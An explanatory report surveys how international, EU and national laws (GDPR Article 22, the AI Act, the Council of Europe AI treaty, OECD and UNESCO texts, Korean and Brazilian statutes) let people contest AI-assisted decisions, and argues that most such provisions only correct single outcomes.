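# The right to contest AI decisions in international and regional law: what the provisions allow and where they only correct

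## What it means to contest an AI decision, and what makes a provision corrective

The right to contest AI decisions is a set of legal rules and non-binding principles that let people challenge a decision an organisation reached with the help of artificial intelligence (AI), or the system behind it. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, employers to sort job applications, and public agencies to look for fraud. The best-known legal text is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. It restricts solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement. Where a contract or the person's consent makes such a decision lawful, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation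 that extends well beyond the EU, and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, have also adopted texts on the subject.

When a bank's system turns down a loan application, the applicant may only want a reason. She may want somebody to look at the file again because she suspects that the system picked up another person's debts. Most often, presumably, she wants the loan. But some people want the organisation to stop using the system. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that people may want to dispute a system's goal, or the idea of automating the task at all. A rule that satisfies one of these wishes may not help with another.

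### Contestation and its neighbours

Contestation means challenging an AI-based decision, or the system behind it, before someone who can change it. A helpline whose staff can only read out the result therefore does not offer contestation.

People most often confuse contesting a decision with having it explained. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, writes that an explanation addresses why a decision was made, while a contest addresses whether it was correct. His example is a loan applicant who learns that she was refused because her credit history is too short and her debt too high for her income. She now understands the refusal, but she cannot check whether the bank read her data correctly, test whether a different figure would have changed the answer, or compare herself with similar applicants. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020), in *Contestable Black Boxes*, make a more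 legal distinction. An explanation describes how a system reached a decision, and can do so accurately even if the decision was unlawful, while a contest examines afterwards whether the organisation followed the relevant rules in that case.

Some evidence suggests that the difference matters in practice. Stewart coded 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among those with a result, challengers who had at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and those with no access succeeded in 1 of 11. Much of this gap almost certainly reflects which disputes reach a court or regulator, as Stewart stresses, and a single researcher did all the coding. The figures therefore do not show that access causes challengers to succeed, but they are consistent with the narrower point that challengers who are given only a reason have little to argue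 from.

An appeal is one form of contestation, in which a person argues that a decision is faulty and asks a body with the necessary power to replace it. Computer scientists also speak of recourse, where the person accepts the decision as given and changes the facts, for example by paying off a debt before applying again. Redress is the result of a successful challenge, such as a new decision, compensation or the reversal of the effects. In human oversight, the organisation's staff watch a system and can step in. They do this whether or not anyone objects, and the affected person usually has no part in it.

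Contestability is the property of an AI system, or of the procedure around it, that makes it possible in practice to challenge a decision. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) describes it as openness to human intervention throughout a system's lifecycle, including both design and use.

### The steps of a challenge

The clearest account of the procedure comes from a public consultation. In 2019 the Australian government proposed eight voluntary principles for AI. One of them was contestability, which it worded as a process for challenging "the use or output of the algorithm". Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, examined the 116 published submissions and analysed the 65 that dealt with contesting, appeals or redress. The sequence that emerged runs roughly like this:

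1. An organisation makes a decision with an AI system.
2. It tells the person that it has made one.
3. It tells the person that they can contest it.
4. It explains the decision, so that the person can judge whether a challenge is worth the trouble and on what grounds.
5. The person objects through some channel, such as an online form or a letter.
6. Somebody reviews the decision and issues a new one.

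The new decision also requires notice, and the cycle repeats until no avenue of review remains. Organisations do leave out the early steps, even though these look trivial. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against the removal of content or a similar measure. Many had received no instructions on how to start an appeal, and some never got an answer.

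Stewart's list of ways contestation fails overlaps with much of this and also covers what happens at the end of the process. A person may be given no reason for the decision, or have a reason but no evidence, or have evidence but no forum in which to present it. The forum may have no standards for deciding who is right. A person may also win and still get nothing, as when a credit bureau admits an error but doesn't correct the record.

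Before a right to contest can work, a legislator, or failing that the organisation itself, has to settle four questions of policy. The first is what people can contest. The submissions mostly favoured decisions with a significant impact, though they did not agree on who should define "significant", and several proposed including training data, design and effects on whole groups. The second is who may contest. The affected person can, but some submissions added representatives and class actions, and the information commissioner of the state of Victoria suggested including people whom a system might affect in the future. The third is who is accountable for the decision, which is difficult to settle when one company builds a system and another uses it. The fourth is what kind of review applies. The body that made the decision can reverse it quickly, whereas review by an ombudsman, regulator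 or court is independent but takes more time and money.

This framework is useful, but it records the views of mostly academics and companies on what the procedure should be. Yurrita and colleagues object that such frameworks are not grounded in the experience of the people affected. They interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, using a scenario based on a system that Amsterdam had designed to detect illegal holiday lets but had not deployed. The participants wanted more than a one-to-one appeal. They wanted to discuss the decision with officials and to get help from legal advisers and others in the same position.

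A more important limit for this report is that completing all six steps of the sequence produces a new decision about the same person but does not change the system.

### Detailed rules, open standards and grounds for a challenge

*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) classifies rights to contest along two axes. The first is how much of the procedure the law fixes in advance. A contestation rule specifies the notice, the deadlines and the form of a complaint, while a contestation standard establishes only that people may contest and leaves the procedure to whoever applies it later. The second axis is whether the law also supplies grounds for contesting. A procedural right gives a person a process, and a substantive right also defines the wrongs that the person can try to prove.

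Crossing the axes gives four types, and existing law has an example of each:

- A detailed rule with substantive grounds: the US Fair Credit Billing Act lists what counts as a billing error on a credit card statement. The cardholder has 60 days to object in writing, and the card company has at most 90 days to resolve the matter.
- A detailed rule without such grounds: under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a user can send a counter-notice after a platform removes an upload because of a copyright complaint. The platform must generally restore the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. It does not have to judge who is right.
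- An open standard with substantive grounds: under the EU's "right to be forgotten", a person can ask a search engine to remove links to information that is, for instance, no longer relevant. The law supplies the grounds, and the search company works out much of the process.
- An open standard without grounds: Article 22 of the GDPR establishes a right to contest, but not who reviews the decision, by what steps, or what would make it wrong.

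An open standard can adapt to settings as different as hiring and credit. But the organisation may end up writing the procedure for challenges against itself. Lyons and colleagues quote Kaminski, who had earlier doubted whether a company will provide a fair process when its interests differ from those of its users.

The axes do not measure whether a successful challenge changes anything beyond the contested decision. A cardholder who wins under the Fair Credit Billing Act, the most demanding of the four schemes, gets one charge corrected, but the company can go on using the same billing software. The same is true of the restored upload, the removed link and, in principle, a decision contested under Article 22.

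### Three tests for a corrective provision

An Australian case shows why reach deserves separate treatment. For four years, the government used an automated system, now known as robodebt, to match welfare payments against tax returns and send debt notices. As Lyons and colleagues recount, the government pressed recipients to prove that they owed nothing, although the law required it to prove the debt. People could go to a tribunal, which overturned debts on grounds that applied to the whole scheme, but the government kept the system running. It conceded that the system was unlawful and agreed to refund the payments only after a class action was launched. Many of those affected had never contested their notices.

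The tribunal procedure was corrective. A corrective provision is a rule that works after the event, examines one case, and at most changes or compensates that result while use of the system continues. Three tests follow from the definition:

- Timing: can people use the provision before the decision, or only after it?
- Object: does the challenge concern one result, or the system, including its purpose, data, design and use?
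- Outcome: what is the most that a successful challenge can achieve? It may change or compensate a result, or it may change or stop the system.

These tests are this report's own and have no legal standing. They build on an existing distinction between contestation before and after a decision. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (Hirsbrunner, Kleemann and Tahraoui, 2025) sorts earlier writing into work on challenges after a decision, work on earlier intervention (such as the legal scholar Marco Almada's proposal that people contest design choices during development), and work that combines the two. It also counts refusing to use AI at all as a form of contestation. Yurrita and colleagues describe recourse and appeal as reactive and confined to the output, which is close to the first two tests.

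Timing alone is too coarse a test of whether a provision is corrective. The robodebt class action came years late but reached the whole scheme, so it looks corrective in its timing but not in its object or outcome. This is a reason to apply the three tests separately and to expect mixed results. Timing still matters, because a family that has spent three years paying a debt it did not owe has lost something that a refund may not restore.

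A challenge to one decision can reveal a fault in the whole system, so separating object from outcome might seem artificial. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* makes this point about US government agencies and regards it as a benefit of individual challenges. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) goes further and argues that contestation should feed back into the rules, with public reports on how challenges change them over time. Challenges can have these effects, but in the robodebt case nothing in the tribunal's rulings on single debts made the government act on the systemic fault the tribunal had found. The test of outcome therefore covers only what a reviewer can order, not what an organisation might choose to learn. Lyons and colleagues cite the AI Now Institute, a US research group, on governments that pointed to their appeals process as a reason to resist oversight and reform.

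Calling a provision "corrective" is not a criticism, because correcting one decision may be all a person needs. A loan applicant is well served by a quick review that grants the loan, and she may have no interest in the bank's scoring model. A corrective provision falls short when the fault lies in the system, because the same error will affect later applicants.

### What a person can rely on

A right's practical effect also depends on the kind of legal text that contains it. An EU regulation, such as the GDPR, applies directly in every member state, so a loan applicant can cite it against a private bank in a national court even if no national statute implements it.

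An EU directive requires member states to achieve a result through their own laws, so people rely mainly on the national law that implements it. If a state misses the deadline, people can invoke a sufficiently clear and unconditional provision of the directive against the state, but not against a private company. This leaves a gap in credit, since most lenders are private. A directive's wording can also weaken before adoption. Svetlichnaya (2025), in *Approaches adopted to the "right to contest" AI decisions*, traces this in the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive. The European Commission had proposed a right to contest an automated assessment of creditworthiness, but the final text gives a right to "request a review" of it.

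The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law places duties on the states that ratify it, not on companies, as Svetlichnaya notes. To rely on the treaty, an individual would normally need a national law that puts it into effect or a court willing to apply it directly. Courts are less likely to apply a treaty directly when it only requires states to adopt measures of their own choosing.

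A recommendation is soft law, which states or companies accept without a legal duty to obey. Perhaps for that reason, it can include broader protections. The Council of Europe's 2020 recommendation on algorithmic systems calls for a hearing, a thorough review and the possibility of a non-automated decision, and it treats the right to contest as one that nobody can waive. Its text provides more than Article 22 of the GDPR. A person cannot sue to enforce it, but a court may consult it when a binding rule is unclear, and a legislature may copy it into law.

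## Which instruments provide for contestation, whom they bind and since when

Many international documents support an applicant rejected by a bank's system, but few help her against the bank. The clearest wording on challenging a decision tends to appear in non-binding recommendations. The Council of Europe's AI treaty has one of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force, and the EU has postponed most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems until at least December 2027. As of December 2026, the main right she can use directly against a company is therefore still Article 22 of the GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016.

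### The OECD principle and its two wordings

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* was the first standard on AI that governments agreed on jointly. Ministers adopted it in May 2019, and G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it a month later. Governments that adhere to it, whether or not they belong to the OECD, should promote and implement its principles. So should "AI actors", which include anyone with an active role in a system's lifecycle, even a bank that only uses a scoring system somebody else built.

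The clause on challenges is in principle 1.3 of the OECD recommendation, on transparency and explainability. Under the original wording, which the OECD still publishes, AI actors should provide meaningful information "to enable those adversely affected by an AI system to challenge its outcome". The challenge was to be based on plain information about the factors and logic behind the decision. In May 2024 the OECD revised the recommendation, partly to deal with generative AI, and separated understanding and challenge into different items. The item on understanding calls for plain information on data sources, factors, processes or logic "where feasible and useful". The item on challenge calls for information that lets people adversely affected by an AI system "challenge its output".

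It is hard to say whether this weakened the clause. The item on challenging results no longer requires plain information about factors and logic, which had been its minimum content. But the qualifier "where feasible and useful" applies only to the item on understanding. Under the current wording, a bank that cannot feasibly describe its model's logic would still owe a refused applicant enough information to challenge the result. The text does not specify how much is enough.

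The switch from "outcome" to "output" could also narrow the clause, though the OECD probably did not intend this. If a loan officer refuses an application after looking at a score, the outcome is the refusal, while the output, on a strict reading, is only the score. But the OECD's definition of an AI system lists decisions among the possible outputs, and its account of the revision mentions only a wish to clarify what information AI actors should provide. A change in principle 1.2 looks more substantial. The 2019 text gave "capacity for human determination" as an example of a safeguard, which the current text replaces with "capacity for human agency and oversight". Determination suggests that a person decides, which oversight does not require.

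The gaps common to both wordings matter more than these differences. Neither version of principle 1.3 specifies who hears the challenge, the deadline for it or what follows if it succeeds. None of the 2019 text's five recommendations to governments, which range from research funding to international co-operation, concerns complaints or redress. In Kaminski and Urban's classification, principle 1.3 is less than an open standard, because the OECD asks for information that people can use in a procedure but leaves the procedure itself to others. The principle is also corrective, because the challenge it describes is to a single outcome or output. Principle 1.4 now provides for shutting down a harmful system, but gives the people affected no role in doing so.

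### UNESCO, the UN and the regional guides

UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, comes closer to an actual procedure in its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in November 2021. Under its transparency principle, people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and to make submissions to a designated staff member who can review and correct it. That counts as contestation, but the reviewer works for the organisation that made the decision, and the submission concerns only that decision. The recommendation separately rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but gives individuals no procedure for invoking this limit.

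The UN General Assembly has been vaguer. Its first general resolution on AI, adopted without a vote in March 2024, encourages states to promote human oversight, for example through review of automated decisions and, "where appropriate and relevant", effective redress for people harmed by them. It contains no right to contest. A second resolution, in July 2024, deals with helping developing countries build AI capacity, and a third, in August 2025, set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. Neither has a contestation clause. The Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, commits governments to effective oversight and remedies for human rights harms from digital technology in general, but has no clause on contesting AI decisions.

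The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, from October 2023, has no contestation clause either. This is not very surprising, because the code is voluntary and addressed to companies that develop the most advanced AI systems, which rarely decide on anybody's loan or benefits themselves. The code encourages these companies to let users and outside researchers report faults after release. Such reports may improve the model, but they do not reopen a decision.

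In South-East Asia, the ten governments then in ASEAN endorsed a guide on AI governance and ethics in February 2024 and added a supplement on generative AI a year later. Both offer voluntary advice to organisations. The guide encourages companies to take feedback from users but creates no right to contest decisions. The African Union's Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, also from 2024, is a policy programme for governments and likewise gives individuals no right to contest a decision.

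Wider government support for these texts has not meant a stronger right to contest. The General Assembly's resolutions have the widest support but offer an affected person less than UNESCO's recommendation does. The Council of Europe has far fewer members, but its 2020 recommendation on algorithmic systems contains the fullest right to contest of all the soft-law texts on AI mentioned here.

### Data protection treaties and standards

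Data protection law dealt with automated decisions long before governments wrote rules for AI. However, the oldest treaty in the field, the Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, has no clause on automated decisions. It has been in force since 1985 and is open to countries outside Europe. It lets a person find out what data an organisation holds about her and have errors corrected. The loan applicant could use it to have another person's debt removed from her file, but not to contest the refusal that followed.

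A 2018 protocol modernises Convention 108, and the amended treaty is known as Convention 108+. Article 9 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them unless their views are taken into consideration. They also have the right to learn the reasoning behind data processing when its results are applied to them. The article does not use the word "contest", and a bank could arguably satisfy it by reading an applicant's letter and then confirming its refusal.

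Convention 108+ was not yet in force as of the latest available count, in mid-May 2026. The Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026) gives the threshold as 38 ratifications, so the protocol was still four short almost eight years after it opened for signature.

The African Union's Malabo Convention, a treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, took similarly long to enter into force. Governments adopted it in 2014, and it took effect in June 2023, after the fifteenth ratification. The convention prohibits decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people that rest solely on automated processing of data about their personal characteristics, but it provides no procedure for contesting a decision that an organisation has made anyway. It binds only the states that have ratified it, a minority of the African Union's 55 members.

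The Ibero-American data protection standards of 2017 are a model for national legislation, written by a network of data protection authorities from Latin America, Spain and Portugal. They do not bind anyone until a legislature copies them into law. Where a solely automated decision is lawful because of a contract or the person's consent, the standards provide for human intervention, an explanation, and the right to give one's view and challenge the decision (*impugnar* in the Spanish text). This closely matches Article 22 of the GDPR and adds an explicit right to an explanation.

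### The Framework Convention: who has joined and whom it covers

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Article 14 goes further than any of the data protection texts. Each party must ensure that affected people have enough information to contest decisions made with an AI system or "substantially informed" by it. Where "relevant and appropriate", the information must also be enough to contest "the use of the system itself". Parties must also give people an effective way to complain to a competent authority.

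The words on use reach beyond the single result. Someone whom a welfare agency's fraud-detection system has flagged could argue that the agency should not run such a system at all. Neither OECD principle 1.3 nor Article 22 of the GDPR mentions this contestation of use. But the treaty's drafting weakens it, because "contest" appears inside a duty to provide information, and Article 14 does not specify who must hear the challenge or whether they must be able to stop the system. The same article's general duty to provide effective remedies applies only as far as a state's other international obligations already require them, and it must also be consistent with the state's own legal system. A state with weak remedies could plausibly argue that it has little to add.

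Under Article 3(1)(a), a party must apply the treaty to AI use by public authorities and by private bodies that act on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system for a ministry. For all other private actors, including banks and most employers, Article 3(1)(b) requires the party to "address risks and impacts", either by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". The party must announce its choice in a declaration and can change it at any time. Article 14, which contains the provisions on contesting a decision, is in Chapter IV, so it extends to a private bank only if the party chooses the first option.

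The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, in a copy dated 23 October 2026, contains three such declarations, and each handles the choice differently:

- Norway will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors.
- Ukraine will take other appropriate measures, which its declaration does not describe.
- The EU will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, but through the AI Act. Its declaration adds that other EU law may contribute.

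The EU's choice probably adds little for an individual. The AI Act provides for explanations and complaints but gives an affected person no right to contest a decision. The reference to other EU law presumably includes the GDPR, whose Article 22 provides such a right, though only for solely automated decisions. If an AI score "substantially informed" a loan officer's refusal, the refusal would come within the wording of Article 14 of the treaty but might fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The declaration does not explain how the EU will close that gap.

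The point is theoretical for now because the treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The database lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state, so four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states. Fifteen member states have signed, among them Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. No EU country has signed in its own name. The other signatories, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay, could supply at most one of the four.

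Late ratifications could not have brought the treaty into force by December. It enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. Even if four governments had ratified the day after the database's October copy, that would have been no earlier than February 2027. There is no sign that they did, as the entries for 5 and 9 November in the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) include no ratification of the AI treaty. Switzerland seems to be among the more active candidates. A September conference in Zurich had the country's path to ratification on its programme, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026).

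### When the AI Act's provisions start to apply

The AI Act, like the GDPR, applies directly to the companies and public bodies it covers, which here are those that develop or use AI systems. Four of its provisions bear on contestation:

- Article 26(11) obliges deployers of certain high-risk systems to tell people that they are using the system to make decisions about them, or to help make such decisions.
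- Article 27 obliges public bodies and some private deployers, including lenders that score individuals, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system.
- Article 85 allows anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the Act to submit a complaint to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it.
- Article 86 gives a person the right to obtain an explanation from the deployer of a decision that rests on a high-risk system's output and significantly affects her.

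All four were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, changed the timetable on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

The amendment delays Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which define high-risk systems and set the duties of those who make or use them. For the systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment and credit scoring, these sections will apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The duties to notify people (Article 26) and to assess effects on their rights (Article 27) are in Section 3, so they will start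 in December 2027 for Annex III systems. Articles 85 and 86 are outside Chapter III and have formally applied since 2 August 2026.

It is much less clear that Article 86 has any effect yet. A loan applicant could argue that it does, because the EU legislature chose which sections to delay and could easily have included Article 86's right to an explanation, but did not. The applicant could add that the article refers to high-risk systems "listed in Annex III", a list that anyone can already consult.

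The bank can argue that no system yet has the legal status on which Article 86 depends. Annex III takes its legal meaning from Article 6, which makes the listed systems high-risk and exempts some that pose no significant risk. Article 6 is in Section 1, so apart from a paragraph on guidelines it does not apply until December 2027.

The bank could also rely on Article 111(2), the transitional rule for older systems. Except for prohibited practices, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the Chapter III date "only if, as from that date", the systems undergo significant design changes. That date is in December 2027, so no credit-scoring system in use today can yet have met this condition. Read literally, the rule exempts deployers of all these systems from Article 86 until then.

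This literal reading is open to challenge, because the recital on Article 111(2) presents the provision as a grace period that gives providers time and spares them additional requirements and certification. The recital does not mention the rights of affected persons, and a court might hesitate to read a rule with that purpose as removing a right. Still, the operative text refers to "this Regulation" as a whole, and the bank's position seems stronger. The amending regulation does not expressly settle the matter. A person who needs an explanation in 2026 would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

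The transitional rule may matter even more after December 2027. If a bank's scoring system enters service before that date and its design never changes significantly, the rule, read literally, would exempt the bank indefinitely. The recital extends the grace period to further units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, but private deployers have no such deadline. Two applicants with similar refusals could then have different rights because only one bank had significantly changed its system's design.

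Article 85 is more usable, because it lets people complain about infringements of rules that already apply. The bans on certain AI practices have applied since February 2025, and a new ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. A complaint about a prohibited practice concerns the system or its use, so it is not confined to a single result. But complainants need an authority to complain to, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) found that several member states had still not appointed authorities for some AI systems a year after the August 2025 deadline.

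In the meantime, a person refused credit in the EU depends mainly on the GDPR. Since 20 November 2026, they should also be able to request a review of an automated creditworthiness assessment if their country implemented the 2023 consumer credit directive on time.

The table lists the texts roughly in order of legal force, each with the verb or phrase that describes what an affected person can do.

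| Instrument | Year | Verb used | Addressee | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | 2016 | contest | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | Applies since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 85 | 2024 | submit a complaint | Market surveillance authorities | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | 2024 | obtain an explanation | Deployers | Formally applies since 2 August 2026; effect before December 2027 doubtful |
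| EU consumer credit directive | 2023 | request a review | Member states, and lenders through national law | National rules due to apply since 20 November 2026 |
| Malabo Convention | 2014 | none (protection from certain decisions) | States that have ratified | In force since June 2023 |
| Convention 108 | 1981 | none on automated decisions | States that have ratified | In force since 1985 |
| Convention 108+ | 2018 | have one's views taken into consideration | States that have ratified | 34 of 38 ratifications in May 2026 |
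| Framework Convention | 2024 | contest; lodge a complaint | Parties, with a choice on private actors | Not in force; one of five ratifications in October 2026 |
| OECD recommendation | 2019, revised 2024 | challenge | Adhering governments and AI actors | Not binding |
| Council of Europe recommendation | 2020 | contest | Member states | Not binding |
| UNESCO recommendation | 2021 | make submissions | Member states and AI actors | Not binding |
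| Ibero-American standards | 2017 | challenge | National legislatures | Not binding |
| UN General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | 2024 | none (mentions review and redress) | UN member states | Not binding |
| Global Digital Compact | 2024 | none (mentions remedies) | UN member states | Not binding |
| G7 Hiroshima code | 2023 | none | Developers of advanced AI | Voluntary |
| ASEAN guide | 2024 | none (mentions feedback) | Organisations in the region | Voluntary |
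| African Union strategy | 2024 | none | African governments | Not binding |

### How South Korea and Brazil turned the principle into rights

South Korea belongs to the OECD, and Brazil adheres to its AI recommendation without being a member. Both governments have therefore accepted that people should be able to challenge an AI system's output. Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3* observes that governments share the concerns behind this principle but address them with different legal requirements. South Korea and Brazil are examples of this.

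South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, does not contain a right to contest. It defines the people whom AI affects and provides that they should be able to obtain a meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. The Act therefore covers what the OECD says about understanding a result but not what it says about challenging one.

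The usable right is in an older statute, the Personal Information Protection Act, under an amendment that took effect in March 2024. A person can refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects her rights or duties. The organisation must then stop applying the decision to her or have a human make it again, unless it has a justified reason not to. A right to refuse is stronger than a right to challenge, because the person does not first have to show an error. But the right does not apply when the decision rests on her consent, a statute or a contract, which could exclude many of the decisions that people most want to dispute.

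Since September 2020, Brazil's General Data Protection Law has let people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, expressly including those that define their credit profile. An applicant can use this right against a private bank and take a refusal to the data protection authority or a court. She cannot insist that a human carry out the review, because Brazil's president vetoed that requirement in 2019. The AI bill that Brazil's Senate approved in December 2024 included separate rights to an explanation, to contest a high-risk system's decisions and to human review.

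Legislators in Korea and Brazil had to add what the OECD text lacks: an organisation with a duty to respond, a description of the decisions that trigger the duty, and an authority that can enforce it. The rights they created apply to a decision about one person. A Korean who refuses a decision, or a Brazilian who obtains a review, may get a different result, but the organisation can keep using the same system for everyone else.

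## Which decisions can be contested

A person who wants to contest a decision must first show that the law covers it. Article 22 of the GDPR gives a right to contest, but only for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person made with a system's help, but it gives only a right to an explanation. The Framework Convention mentions contestation and covers both kinds of decision, but it is not yet in force. A loan applicant may therefore have weaker rights if a bank employee looked at the file than if the software rejected the application on its own.

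### The conditions of Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when an organisation makes a decision about a person based solely on automated processing, and the decision changes her legal position or affects her in a similarly significant way. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives the cancellation of a contract and the refusal of a social benefit as examples of legal effects. The GDPR's recitals, which precede its articles and explain them, mention online recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application as examples of similarly significant effects.

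Most targeted advertising falls below this threshold, and many small disadvantages that add up probably do too. If a shop's software keeps showing a customer more expensive offers, that customer may lose more in a year than someone refused a single small loan, but no single offer is likely to count as significant.

The word "solely" excludes many more people. In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful. Approving every score is not enough, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. Dutch courts had to decide whether Uber's staff had been meaningfully involved in deactivating drivers' accounts. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that staff had reviewed the cases, so Article 22 did not apply. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that it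 did apply to several drivers, because Uber had not shown that its staff did much more than confirm what the software had found.

A reviewer who has full authority but almost always agrees with the system is a harder case. The system may be good, or the reviewer may have stopped checking, and a rejected applicant cannot tell which. An organisation can also take its decisions outside Article 22 by adding a competent reviewer. This is partly what the legislature wanted, since the rule exists to keep a human answerable. But the applicant then loses the right to contest the decision, even if the reviewer repeats the software's mistake.

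When the police and other authorities process data to prevent or prosecute crime, a separate directive from 2016 applies instead of the GDPR. It prohibits solely automated decisions with adverse legal or similarly significant effects unless a law authorises them and provides at least for human intervention. Its operative article contains no right to contest. National security is outside EU data protection law.

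### Three exceptions, and a right to contest under two of them

An organisation may make a solely automated decision in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Where the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

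Paragraph 3 contains the rights to human intervention, to give one's view and to contest the decision, but it applies only to the contract and consent exceptions. If a law authorises the decision instead, that law must itself contain "suitable measures" to protect the person. This is probably because a legislature can fit the safeguards to the decision it is authorising. Public authorities also tend to work under administrative law that already provides for appeals.

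This arrangement matters most for people who deal with the state, because tax offices and benefits agencies usually act under a statute rather than a contract or consent. What these people can contest therefore depends on the law their parliament passed. Germany's data protection act is more generous than another country's law might be. It lets insurers apply binding fee schedules for medical treatment automatically, but a person whose claim is not granted in full has the same three rights as under paragraph 3.

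The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap somewhat in its SCHUFA judgment. Drawing on the recitals, it concluded that the safeguards in an authorising law must include at least human intervention, the chance to give one's view and the right to challenge the decision. The outcome of the case did not depend on that point, however, and someone whose national law omits these safeguards would probably have to go to court to obtain them.

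If none of the exceptions applies, the decision is unlawful, and the person does not need the corrective right to contest in paragraph 3. She can object that the organisation should not have automated the decision at all, without showing that the software misjudged her. The 2017 guidelines interpret Article 22 as a prohibition, not as a right that people must invoke, and the Court has since confirmed that interpretation. A data protection authority can therefore enforce the prohibition in paragraph 1 without waiting for anyone to contest an individual result, and an order to stop the practice would protect everyone subject to it.

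### The SCHUFA judgment

Credit decisions often involve a credit bureau that calculates a score and a bank that buys the score and decides on the loan. Before December 2023, the bureau could argue that Article 22 did not apply to it because it decided nothing, and the bank could argue the same because an employee made the final decision.

SCHUFA is Germany's main credit bureau. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some allegedly incorrect entries. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but it treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said it only supplied information to its customers, who made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ took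 the authority to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice (C-634/21).

On 7 December 2023 the Court held that calculating a score is itself a solely automated decision under Article 22 when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that "decision" has a wide meaning and can include the result of a calculation, and that calculating the score was clearly automated. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score leads the bank to refuse the loan in almost every case, so the score already affected the applicant significantly.

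The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not use her rights against the bureau, which knew how the score was produced. The bank would owe her information that it generally did not have. This is a strong argument for applying Article 22 to the bureau, because splitting the work between two companies would otherwise remove a protection that applies when one company does everything.

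Since the judgment, an applicant can take her challenge to the bureau. The bureau also needs one of the three exceptions to produce such scores lawfully. When the Wiesbaden judges referred the case, they doubted whether Germany's statutory rule on scoring qualifies as an authorising law, and the Court left that question for them to examine. If no exception applies, the prohibition covers the bureau's scoring for any lender that relies strongly on it, not only OQ's score.

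The Court did not define "draws strongly". A lender that rejects nearly everyone below a certain score clearly does so, but a lender that weighs the score against income, savings and an interview may not. It is also uncertain whether the reasoning extends to a company whose own software produces a score for its staff to use. The staff could draw strongly on that score, but the argument about a gap between two companies would not apply. A bureau can recalculate a score but cannot grant a loan. A successful challenge to the score may help the applicant with every lender that buys it, whereas reversing a refusal changes only one decision, but the scoring model stays the same.

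### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 applies when a deployer makes a decision "on the basis of" the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, even if the decision is not fully automated. The right can therefore still apply when a recruiter reads a system's ranking before rejecting a candidate. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, which the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. That last condition is fairly easy to satisfy, because it depends on the person's own view.

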